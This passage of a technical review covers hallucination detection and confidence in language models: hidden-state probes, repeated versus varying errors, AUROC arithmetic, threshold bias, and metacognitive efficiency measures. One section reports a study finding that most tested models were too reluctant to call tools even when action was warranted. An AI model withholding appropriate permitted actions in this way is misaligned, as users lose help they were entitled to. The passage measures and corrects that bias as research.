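| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views alone scored 0.87 on unassociated errors, so much of the probes' success there could come from detecting that a person is obscure. The sorting rule also helps the attention probe because, by definition, unassociated errors depend less on the name than the average correct answer does. Associated errors all depend on it more than average, so even the scores of 0.58 to 0.69 may partly reflect the rule.

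### Why associated errors look like correct recall

Earlier research describes factual recall in three steps. Early layers add what the model has learned about a person to the hidden states of the name, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and later layers extract the answer. When Cheang and colleagues disrupted each step, correct answers and associated errors responded similarly, while unassociated errors changed far less.

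In early layers, the hidden states of the last token are nearly alike because the prompts share a template. They diverge as they take in information about the person. By layer 25, their average cosine similarity (1 means that two vectors point the same way) had fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2 among both correct answers and associated errors, but only to 0.5 among unassociated errors. A probe can therefore detect an unassociated error by how little information about the person the hidden state contains. It can't detect associated errors this way, because a hidden state full of information about Obama can lead to the right city for one question and the wrong city for another.

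Retraining the model also failed to separate associated errors from correct answers. The researchers trained Llama to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. On new prompts, it refused 82 percent of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28 percent of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5 percent of those it had answered correctly.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. The word "mainly" matters because the last-token probe still performs above chance, with an AUROC of 0.69 (95 percent interval 0.66 to 0.72). The evidence covers only four kinds of fact and two fairly small models.

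The mix of errors depends on whom users ask about. For people in the least-viewed third of the popularity scale, 1 percent of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94 percent were unassociated errors. For those in the most-viewed third, 14 percent were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated. Associated errors therefore rise from about 1 percent of all errors to 29 percent. A product whose users mostly ask about famous people will have more of the errors that these probes miss.

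### Errors that repeat across samples

*The Detectability Gap* sorts errors by whether a model repeats the same wrong answer. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered each question three times, and a question counted as an error if none of the three answers contained the reference answer. An error counted as repeated if at least two answers matched and as varying if all three differed. For example, one model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport the footballer Masahito Noto plays. When asked who composed "The Mission", the same model answered "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors". The correct answer was Ennio Morricone.

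The study first used disagreement among the three answers as the detector. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.96 for varying errors and 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated ones. The paper acknowledges that this gap is partly circular, because disagreement also defines the groups. Three different answers give the highest possible disagreement score, so a question with a varying error automatically ranks above every question on which two answers matched.

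To reduce the circularity, the researchers kept the groups fixed and changed the detector. The gap between the groups was 0.13 to 0.29 when the score measured differences in wording across the full responses, and 0.08 to 0.26 when it measured differences in meaning. Both scores still measure variation among the same samples. In a smaller test with 18 samples per question, the researchers used nine to define the groups and the other nine to compute the scores. The gap was about 0.3 on trivia, but only 0.07 for wording and 0.02 for meaning on PopQA, a set of questions about people and works of varying fame.

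The strictest test uses a record of how each answer was generated instead of comparing samples. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, are diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over 128 steps rather than writing from left to right. The researchers recorded when each answer token became fixed and how confident the model was at that point (a denoising trace). A detector trained on LLaDA's traces scored 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors and 0.72 to 0.89 on varying ones. The gap was about 0.1 and statistically significant on all three datasets. Dream's gaps ranged from 0.04 to 0.16, and only the largest was significant. Repeated errors are thus still somewhat harder to detect, but most of the original gap came from using disagreement between samples as the score.

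These results come from sampled answers and denoising traces, so they do not show how large the gap is for a forecast made from hidden states at the end of a prompt. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested hidden states in *Too Consistent to Detect*, but took them from the end of the answer. They counted an error as repeated only if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the greedy answer. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, a probe's AUROC was 0.93 for varying errors and 0.79 for repeated ones. The AUROC of semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of sampled answers differ, fell from 0.92 to 0.52.

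Consistent errors and associated errors overlap but are not the same. Cheang and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and measured how well agreement among them separated errors from correct answers. The AUROC was 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated errors. Associated errors are more stable across samples, but many of them must still vary.

### How the mix of errors sets the total

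If a share r of the errors are repeated, the random bad case in an AUROC comparison is a repeated error with probability r, so

total AUROC = r · AUROC(repeated) + (1 − r) · AUROC(varying)

The formula holds if one score ranks all cases and both groups of errors are compared with the same good cases. On trivia, 77.4 percent of LLaDA's errors were repeated, and the disagreement score had AUROCs of 0.506 and 0.963 for the two groups:

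0.774 × 0.506 + 0.226 × 0.963 = 0.61

If only 30 percent of the errors were repeated, the total would be 0.83, with no change in how well the detector handles either group. (The share r is separate from the base rate of errors, which affects precision but leaves AUROC unchanged.)

Dream comes close to that second case. Only 30.3 percent of its trivia errors were repeated, and disagreement had an AUROC of 0.511 on repeated errors and 0.881 on varying ones, for a total of 0.77. Disagreement is at chance on repeated errors for both models, and it does better on LLaDA's varying errors than on Dream's. Comparing only the totals would wrongly suggest that it works much better on Dream.

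The share r also depends on the rule for deciding whether two answers match. Under a stricter rule, which requires each answer to imply the other, LLaDA's repeated share on trivia falls from 77 to 44 percent. Because the scores and questions are the same, the total for the disagreement score stays fixed and the group AUROCs must change. Any report of the group AUROCs should therefore state the matching rule.

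The same arithmetic applies to the associated errors. Answer probability needs no training, so one score can cover both groups of Llama's errors. The detector scores 0.49, no better than chance, on the 1,406 associated errors, which are 16 percent of the total, and 0.86 on the other 84 percent. The combined score of 0.80 looks respectable despite the chance-level result on the associated errors.

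Repeated errors may make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors became much rarer as models grew, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that trend continues, the total AUROC of an agreement-based detector will fall with model size even if its score on each group stays the same. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may have a different mix of errors.

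The mix of error types also varies between datasets. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) attribute 47.6 percent of errors on trivia questions and 7.2 percent on mathematics word problems to false knowledge that the model had learned. They suggest that such differences help explain why no detector is best on every benchmark. They sorted errors by different rules for different datasets, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

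### What a forecast could add for repeated errors

In principle, monitors can forecast repeated errors well. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, random sampling no longer limits AUROC. The soft targets that Miftakhova and Zaytsev use as training labels also correctly give a repeated error the maximum risk of 1, whereas a score based on agreement gives it the lowest possible risk. It is uncertain whether the hidden state contains enough information to tell a repeated error from a repeated correct answer.

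*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested probes for consistent errors on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. It kept only the questions on which eight sampled answers all agreed, so agreement could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A probe applied to the prompt before generation had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73 on three models, which was 0.07 to 0.16 higher than a trained combination of output signals. Also using the answer raised the AUROC by about 0.04 for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B and by almost nothing for Llama-3.1-8B. These small gains are consistent with the prompt largely determining the answer.

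If the scores follow normal distributions with equal variance, these forecasts would catch 18 to 22 percent of the repeated errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. That share is modest, but each forecast takes one pass over the prompt, and the forecasts cover errors that sampling eight answers would not reveal.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, propose that such errors may be visible inside the model when its layers converge on an answer too early. They call these errors stubborn hallucinations and distinguish them from confused hallucinations, in which the model's internal processing is unstable. Their detector, GHOST, mainly targets confused hallucinations, with early convergence as an additional signal, and combines these internal measures with output probabilities. (*The Detectability Gap* uses the same word for repeated errors, but the two are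 unrelated.) On four datasets, including RAGTruth and PopQA, Mao and colleagues found that GHOST outperformed other detectors with access to the model's internals, and that it needed over 90 percent less computation than methods that treat the model as a black box.

Early convergence could help a monitor forecast errors because the monitor could look for it at the last prompt token, before any answer exists. But a model may also converge early when it recalls a fact correctly, and the overlap that Cheang and colleagues found between associated errors and correct recall makes this a serious concern. A fair test would compare consistent errors only with correct answers that the model gives just as consistently. A good score over all errors would not show that the monitor can forecast the consistent ones, since the score could come entirely from the inconsistent ones.

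*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) compares methods of detecting errors on questions that a model answers highly consistently. Two existing measures of how hidden states vary had AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.76, and the paper's own method had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.78. This method adds random noise to the input vectors and measures how much the gradient changes, where the gradient is the adjustment to the model's weights that would make its answer more likely. The gradient is expected to change more for a memorized error than for a fact the model learned from many contexts. The method needs the finished answer, so it can't forecast errors. Liew and colleagues warn that it may also flag rare facts that are true.

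An operator can also test whether an answer depends on a misleading association. In an example from Tong and colleagues, a question describes a musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called All-Stars, and offers Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart as possible answers. The model chooses Clapton, although only Stewart fits. They attribute this to the record label being more strongly linked to Clapton in the training data. If they are right, removing the label should shift the model toward Stewart, whereas removing the decisive clue from a question the model answers correctly should mostly leave it uncertain.

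A classifier trained on such changes reached an AUROC of 0.91 on questions about scientists where the model had separately shown that it knew the facts. SAPLMA, the hidden-state probe, reached 0.67, and semantic entropy reached 0.52. The method needs two candidate answers to compare and many passes per question, so it takes far more compute than a forecast from the prompt. Rewording the whole question is a simpler check. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear under some equivalent wording from errors that persist under every wording tested. Repeated sampling of one prompt cannot detect this difference.

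A second model can also help, because repeated errors are often specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B did the same on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. When Tan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B read Llama-3.1-8B's answers and added a probe on Qwen's hidden states, the AUROC for repeated trivia errors rose from 0.79 to 0.85. Much of this gain may come from checking the answer, which a monitor cannot do when forecasting.

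## A model that ranks conclusions correctly but always answers yes

The detectors in the previous section missed errors because their scores did not separate errors from correct answers. A detector whose scores do separate them can fail just as badly if its threshold is in the wrong place. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli report an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, which also contains the tests of written conclusions covered earlier.

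The model judged whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises, so the experiment does not test forecasts of hallucinations. It is useful here because every question has a known right answer and the model answers in one word, so no grader has to interpret free text and a probe cannot pick up hints from how the answer is written.

### 1,200 conclusions, half of them altered

The arguments come from *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025), which used GPT-5 to create 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps and write each one out on 20 different topics, such as weather or sports. For each of the 600 English arguments, the model judged the true conclusion in one trial and an altered version in another, for a total of 1,200 trials.

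Each altered version differs from the original by one edit that changes the meaning. The edit reverses a claim in 527 of them, for instance by adding "not", and swaps people or things in the rest. One true conclusion is "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested" (CI is software that tests code automatically). Its altered version swaps "application" and "module", so it uses the same words but does not follow from the premises.

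Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe on 29 structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this until they had tested every structure. A random split would have put the same argument, on different topics, in both the training and test sets.

### A good ranking and a bad threshold

Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested, answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so it was right exactly half the time. The probe on the hidden state at the answer token reached an AUROC of 0.964. Using that token gave the probe no unfair advantage, since the answer was always YES.

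The researchers then looked at the scores from which the model picks its answer. A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token, and a higher logit means a more probable token. The margin is

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

If the model has to choose between YES and NO, it picks YES whenever the margin m is above zero. The margin's AUROC was 0.887, so valid conclusions usually had higher margins than altered ones. But the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero and even the lowest was positive, so the model would pick YES every time.

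The one-word answers don't show that the model ranks conclusions correctly, because they are all YES. If a valid conclusion is the signal and YES is the alarm, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are both 1. With the log-linear correction, d' is 0 and c is −3.1, but this c depends only on the number of trials. The formulas separate sensitivity from bias only when the responses vary. Computing d' from the margin instead gives about 1.7.

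Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold for the margin on 29 structures at a time and applied it to the thirtieth. The threshold was near 2.93 each time, and accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent, which is about as high as changing the threshold can raise it. When half the cases are valid and the two score distributions are normal with equal widths, the best threshold lies midway between their means and gives an accuracy of Φ(d'/2), which is 80 percent here. The same formula gives 90 percent for the probe, which reached 89.8 percent.

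| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The larger models have well-placed thresholds, so a new threshold changes little. However, when the 8B model could write freely, its accuracy was only 84.8 percent because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO.

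Two other changes to the small model had about the same effect as the fitted number. Setting the threshold at the median margin also gave 81.0 percent accuracy, but this works only because half the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 81.9 percent, while the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model write out its reasoning gave 90.2 percent. No threshold on the original margin would reach that, so the written steps probably add information.

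Prompt wording also seems to affect accuracy mainly through the threshold. Across 90 combinations of model and prompt, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). A threshold fitted to one wording therefore worked less well for another. Accuracy was 77 to 83 percent when the two wordings had similar average margins and 63 to 75 percent when the averages were about two standard deviations apart.

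### What the probe adds to the margin

The probe beats the margin by about 0.08 in AUROC for the smallest model and 0.01 for the two larger ones. Without the margin as a baseline, the experiment would look like strong evidence of hidden knowledge, since the answers contain no information and the probe is nearly perfect. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits.

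A probe gave the right verdict on 52 of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong. It was right on 95.0 percent of all questions, compared with the model's 93.2 percent, so it must also have got wrong about 30 questions that the model answered correctly.

The probe's score partly reflects how plausible a conclusion sounds, as well as logic. Many altered conclusions sound odd on their own, so a probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, and 0.933 on reversed claims. When the edit only swapped roles within a sentence, the score was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, which is better evidence that the model relates the conclusion to the argument. The researchers ran this control only on probes, so part of the margin's 0.887 may come from plausibility too.

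The conclusion about hidden knowledge may not extend to factual questions. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured how often a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. A probe beat every score based on the model's output in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. Its average advantage was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama. The best output score was P(True), the model's own probability that an answer is true.

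### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be uninformative:

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | A new threshold |
| Verdict not read out | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the hidden states, or more training |
| Verdict absent | Low | Low | Neither a new threshold nor a linear probe |

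Qwen3-0.6B's logic judgments mostly fit the first diagnosis. *Represented but misread* reports a clear case of the second. It asked language models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. For the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, which had not been trained as assistants, a linear probe separated true from false statements perfectly, but both models nearly always answered "False".

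When the log-probabilities of the two answers were compared, d' was only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. Their problem therefore differs from Qwen's, although the answers alone look like the same problem with the opposite word. The best threshold would make OLMo 2 about 66 percent accurate if its scores follow normal curves of equal width. Apertus tended to rank false statements above true ones, which a badly placed threshold cannot cause. Both models may have responded to whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". Fine-tuning on example dialogues fixed most of the problem, raising d' to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to the highest measurable value, 4.54, for Apertus.

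Villuri and colleagues also found a reversed ranking. When Qwen3-4B had to answer with the letters A and B instead of words, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 for one order of the options. Reversing the margin would make its ranking almost perfect, but you need labeled examples to know that the ranking is reversed.

### The maze

To test the third diagnosis, the researchers needed a task on which the model might have no verdict. They described an ant that starts at the origin of a grid and makes moves such as "move 3 units left". The model had to classify a stated final position as correct or incorrect. Each wrong position was the true end of another ant's path, so the position alone could not reveal whether it was correct. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

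Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581. With 1,600 trials, the probe's weak signal is probably real, but by the formula above it corresponds to an accuracy of only about 56 percent. The method therefore does not give a high score when the model has worked out almost nothing. Writing out the moves one by one might still help the model, because that adds computation.

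For paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. By the same formula, a new threshold would make the answers about 56 percent accurate and the probe about 65 percent. Unlike in the logic task, the margin does not reflect most of the available information.

### When models decide to act

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply the same split to models that decide whether to act, for example by calling a tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64). But they need opposite corrections, because gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool even when it should (c = 0.76), while Phi-3.5-mini usually calls it, including in many cases where it shouldn't (c = −0.64).

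The researchers built a test of 1,880 questions about whether using a tool is wise in a physical situation. For instance, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scores each action by how much closer it brings the situation to normal, and the correct answer is Yes if the score is above zero. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's share of Yes answers at each score. The slope of the curve measures sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crosses one half is the criterion. Of 21 models with a reliable estimate, 18 were too reluctant to act. As in the logic task, Qwen3-0.6B did no better than always answering Yes.

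The main result is that the criterion can move without a change in sensitivity. The researchers added a vector to a model's hidden states to make it more willing to act, then trained the original model to imitate the altered version. In all four models they trained, the criterion moved toward acting and sensitivity did not change significantly, although the data could not rule out a meaningful change in two of them. Accuracy on new questions rose by 1 to 5 points because all four models had been too reluctant to act. On other benchmarks, accuracy rose by up to 6 points where a model had been too reluctant. It mostly fell where a model had been too ready to act, once by almost 10 points.

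Training on the correct answers instead raised sensitivity, and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points. This gain did not transfer reliably to other benchmarks, although the shift in criterion did. On the researchers' own test, much of that shift was a preference for the word "Yes", and most of the shift reversed when they asked whether using the tool was a mistake.

Unequal spreads can greatly distort a d' computed at a single threshold. In one of their results, the retrained Qwen3-8B's d' rose by 0.72 while its AUROC fell by 0.012, on a benchmark where the model judges whether a problem contains enough information to solve it. The z-ROC on that benchmark had a slope of 1.42.

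### Checking a monitor whose alarms fail

Researchers should compare a probe with the model's own output scores before claiming that the probe reveals hidden knowledge. For example, Ji and colleagues asked a model whether it could answer a query accurately, and it nearly always said yes. The model may have had no useful information, or its threshold may have been as badly placed as Qwen's. The AUROC of the YES-minus-NO margin would help distinguish these explanations, and a monitor can compute the margin before the model answers the query.

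A developer whose monitor raises too many or too few alarms should compute its AUROC on recent, graded outputs before replacing it. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested probes that detect unsafe prompts. A threshold meant to give 5 percent false alarms on one collection of harmless prompts gave 27 percent with one probe and 31 percent with another on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the scores are normally distributed, a rise of only about one standard deviation in the scores of harmless prompts would produce this increase.

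The probe with the 31 percent false alarm rate still ranked prompts well. At a threshold that caught 90 percent of the unsafe prompts, it raised false alarms on only 9.8 percent of the safe ones. It needed a new threshold set on prompts like those it would monitor.

The corruption probe that Goel and colleagues tested produced scores that did not predict which corrupted prompts would lead to wrong answers, so it needs a better signal. A stricter threshold would produce fewer alarms, but those alarms would be right about as often as alarms raised at random.

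## Measuring metacognitive efficiency: a study revised after its scores failed

A model's confidence may separate its right answers from its wrong ones just because the task is easy for it. Psychologists therefore distinguish metacognitive sensitivity from metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to what task performance would allow. Efficiency is hard to measure. One large study of language models revised first its measure and then its answer labels, and several of its early conclusions no longer held.

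### Decisions and judgements about decisions

A Type 1 decision is about the world, such as whether a sentence comes from speech or writing. A Type 2 judgement is about the decision itself, and is usually a confidence rating. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, count a confident correct answer as a Type 2 hit and a confident wrong answer as a Type 2 false alarm. This reverses the convention for monitors, where an alarm on a bad output is a hit. Switching conventions leaves d' and AUROC unchanged and flips the sign of c.

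Type 2 AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC of a monitor for factual errors is the same quantity, with the probe's score in place of the confidence rating.

Counting how often confidence agrees with correctness can be misleading. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no replies matched its results on 90.7 percent of questions, but it answered 92.7 percent correctly, so always replying yes would have matched more often. It replied yes for about 97 percent of the questions it got right and 88 percent of those it got wrong, which gives a d' of only 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower agreement rate, 81.9 percent, but a higher d' of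 0.95.

Fleming and Lau advise against computing d' from Type 2 rates in this way, because it assumes that confidence is normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, and the distributions are usually far from normal. Type 2 AUROC avoids that assumption, but it still depends on how well the person or model does the original task.

### From d' to meta-d'

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d' in 2012 to correct measures of metacognition for task performance. They start from the fact that confidence cannot be informative if the decisions are pure guesses. Someone guessing between two options is right half the time, but nothing in the evidence separates the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones.

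Suppose each sentence produces a value x, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is d'/2 for spoken sentences and −d'/2 for written ones. An unbiased observer answers "spoken" when x is above zero, and an ideal observer is more confident the farther x lies from zero. If this observer reports high confidence whenever x is more than k away from zero, the Type 2 hit and false-alarm rates are

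H₂ = Φ(d'/2 − k) / Φ(d'/2)

F₂ = Φ(−d'/2 − k) / Φ(−d'/2)

With d' = 2 and k = 1, the observer is right 84 percent of the time. It has high confidence in 59 percent of its right answers and 14 percent of its wrong ones.

Another model with the same d' might be highly confident in 59 percent of its right answers and 36 percent of its wrong ones. An ideal observer would produce those two rates if its d' were only 1 (and k were 0.73). Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings, so this model's meta-d' is 1. With several confidence levels, there may be no value that fits all the rates exactly, so researchers choose the one that makes the observed ratings most probable.

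The usual measure of efficiency is the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d' / d'

The ratio in the example is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings are as informative as the evidence behind the decisions allows. The ratio can exceed 1 if the ratings use information that the decisions did not, such as evidence that arrives later. Fleming and Lau warn that the ratio can take extreme values when d' is small.

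Dividing by d' matters because even an ideal observer's Type 2 AUROC depends on the task. For the observer described here, the AUROC is 0.66 when d' is 1, 0.80 when d' is 2 and 0.90 when d' is 3, while the M-ratio is 1 in all three cases.

### Why the ratio fails on open questions

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) applied these ideas to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions people had typed into Google at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. The study measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. It used no hidden states, and it made no forecasts because these probabilities describe an answer the model has already written.

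The first version, from March 2026, reported M-ratios. But calculating meta-d' requires a decision between two categories, and a question such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor in 1968 doesn't involve one. The study therefore treated correct answers as one category and wrong answers as the other. It sorted the answers into eight bins by token probability and calculated d' by treating the upper four bins as one response and the lower four as the other. It then used the bins within each half as confidence ratings to calculate meta-d'.

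Both d' and meta-d' then measure how well the same token probabilities separate the same right and wrong answers. If the probabilities follow normal curves of equal width, meta-d' equals d' and the M-ratio is 1. This holds whether d' is 0.3 or 3, so a model whose confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones would still score as perfectly efficient.

| Model | d' | Meta-d' | M-ratio (95% interval) | Type 2 AUROC |
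|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.946 | 0.991 | 1.05 (0.91–1.19) | 0.752 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 1.407 | 1.474 | 1.05 (0.95–1.15) | 0.843 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.386 | 1.362 | 0.98 (0.89–1.08) | 0.838 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.597 | 1.361 | 0.85 (0.77–0.94) | 0.861 |

The results for trivia fit this explanation, with three of the four ratios within 0.05 of 1. The first version concluded that Mistral had the most knowledge but was worst at monitoring it. But Mistral also had the most unequal curves, which can move the ratio away from 1 even if no information is lost between decision and confidence. The third version, from July 2026, acknowledges that the ratio is undefined for open questions because they don't involve the required kind of Type 1 decision.

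The M-ratio also becomes very noisy in small subsets. The first version's estimates for Gemma ranged from 0.81 on science and technology to 1.51 on geography. A related experiment from April 2026 ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 questions at two levels of numerical precision. Arts and literature went from the lowest M-ratio of four subjects (0.61) to the highest (1.54), while the ranking of the subjects by Type 2 AUROC stayed the same. This suggests that the M-ratio changed much more than the confidence signal did. The experiment's published conclusion, that lower precision reorganizes the model's metacognition, is still based on the M-ratio.

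### Counting the uncertainty that confidence removes

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. It starts from the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct before anyone sees the confidence rating. If a share a of the answers is correct, this uncertainty, called entropy, is

H(correct) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

It is 1 bit when half of the answers are correct and 0 when all or none are. The mutual information I(correct; confidence) is the average amount by which the confidence rating reduces this uncertainty. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the uncertainty that confidence removes:

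efficiency = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

Dayan works through the numbers for a person who judged which way a pattern was tilted. The person was right in 855 of 998 judgements, so the entropy of correct versus incorrect judgements was 0.593 bits. They were right in 415 of the 420 judgements they made with high confidence and 440 of the 578 they made with low confidence. The average entropy within these two groups is 0.499 bits, so knowing the person's confidence reduced the uncertainty by 0.094 bits, or 16 percent.

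The calculation needs only a count of right and wrong answers at each confidence level. It works for open-ended questions and doesn't assume normal distributions. But dividing confidence into more levels tends to raise the score, and chance patterns inflate it in small samples. Cacioli therefore reports the score when confidence and correctness are paired at random.

### What changed when the labels changed

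The second version used the new measure and reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was about its errors. Its explanation was that an accurate model's remaining errors are near misses, which are harder to detect. The third version withdraws the claim because the answer labels were biased.

The original scorer accepted an answer if it matched a reference exactly or was at least 85 percent similar to it. If the reference is "Rod Steiger" and the model writes "The winner was Rod Steiger", the similarity is only 59 percent, so the scorer marks a correct answer wrong. This penalizes wordy models. It can also distort the measure of confidence, because token probabilities may vary with answer length and so help predict which answers the scorer will reject.

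The corrected scorer also accepts answers that contain the reference answer. On trivia, Llama-3-8B-Base's measured accuracy rose from 42.8 percent in the first version to 47.8 percent in the third, and Gemma's rose from 60.0 to 62.7 percent. The rank correlation between accuracy and the new efficiency measure is now −0.80 on trivia and 0.00 on the Google questions. With only four models, 4 of the 24 possible orderings give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so the trivia result is weak evidence for a general rule, as even a perfect inverse ranking would have been.

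Some findings survived the correction. Efficiency still differs between models by a factor of 1.98, and Gemma's confidence is the least informative on both sets of questions. It also differs between subjects:

| Model | Science and technology | Geography | History and politics | Arts and literature | Sports | Pop culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | 0.256 | 0.284 | 0.297 | 0.324 | 0.269 | 0.331 |
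| Llama-3-Instruct | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.244 | 0.314 | 0.350 | 0.345 |
| Mistral | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.303 |
| Gemma | 0.079 | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.191 | 0.127 | 0.275 |

Science and technology has the lowest value for every model, although Gemma's values for science and geography are nearly the same. In the first version, science was the best-monitored subject for both Mistral and Llama-3-Base, as measured by M-ratio. The measure and the labels both changed between versions, so comparing the results can't separate the effects of the two changes.

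Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 made the models less accurate but barely changed the efficiency of three of them, which varied by 0.027 or less. Efficiency varied by 0.103 for Llama-3-Base, whose confidence became more informative as its accuracy fell. The first version of the study also reported that temperature affected accuracy and confidence differently, but it based that finding on d' and meta-d'.

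The correction probably also affects the unequal curves reported in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, because three of the four models' answers come from that earlier study. The slopes there ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 but range from 0.78 to 1.18 with the corrected labels, so part of the inequality may have come from the scorer.

The labels still contain errors. In a blind check of 630 answers from seven models, 18.4 percent of the answers that the corrected scorer rejected were correct. This error rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. If the 18.4 percent rate applied to Llama-3-Base, its accuracy on trivia would be about 57 percent instead of 47.8 percent. Small differences between models could easily change again with better labels.

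### The gain from abstaining

The third version also reports a model's accuracy when it withholds the half of its answers with the lowest confidence. Llama-3-Base scored 74.0 percent on the remaining half, 26.3 points above its accuracy on all questions. Llama-3-Instruct gained 24.4 points, from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, and Gemma gained 17.4, from 62.7 to 80.1 percent.

Across the four models, the order of the gains matched the order of the efficiency scores exactly. Under the old labels the rank correlation had been 0.80, so this is the one result that became stronger. (A sentence left over from the second version still names Mistral as the model that benefits most. That conflicts with the new results, in which Mistral's confidence is less informative than Llama-3-Base's in every subject.)

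The match is less impressive than it sounds, because both quantities come from the same confidence scores and labels. A measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers should predict the gain from dropping the least confident answers.

Cacioli argues that base accuracy matters less here because each gain compares a model with itself. But accuracy limits how much a model can gain. Llama-3-Base was right on 47.8 percent of the questions, so the best possible half of its answers would be 95.6 percent accurate, a gain of 47.8 points. Llama-3-Instruct could gain at most 41.6 points and Gemma 37.3. As a share of the possible gain, Llama-3-Instruct comes first with 59 percent, overtaking Llama-3-Base with 55 percent, and Gemma stays last with 47 percent.

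### The new measure and the base rate

Dividing by H(correct) is meant to make results comparable across models with different error rates. The 10,000-prompt monitor, whose AUROC is 0.80 at every base rate, provides a test of this. The table shows the share of uncertainty about the output that the monitor removes, first with the alarms alone and then with the full score, assuming the scores follow normal curves of equal width.

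| Information used | 30% of outputs bad | 2% of outputs bad |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm or no alarm, lenient threshold | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Alarm or no alarm, strict threshold | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Full score | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The same monitor loses between a quarter and almost half of its measured efficiency when the base rate falls from 30 to 2 percent. A difference between two models, or between two subjects, could therefore come from their error rates alone. Error rates probably don't explain the order of Cacioli's four models, because Type 2 AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, ranks them the same way on both sets of questions. Cacioli acknowledges that AUROC would have supported the same conclusions about those rankings.

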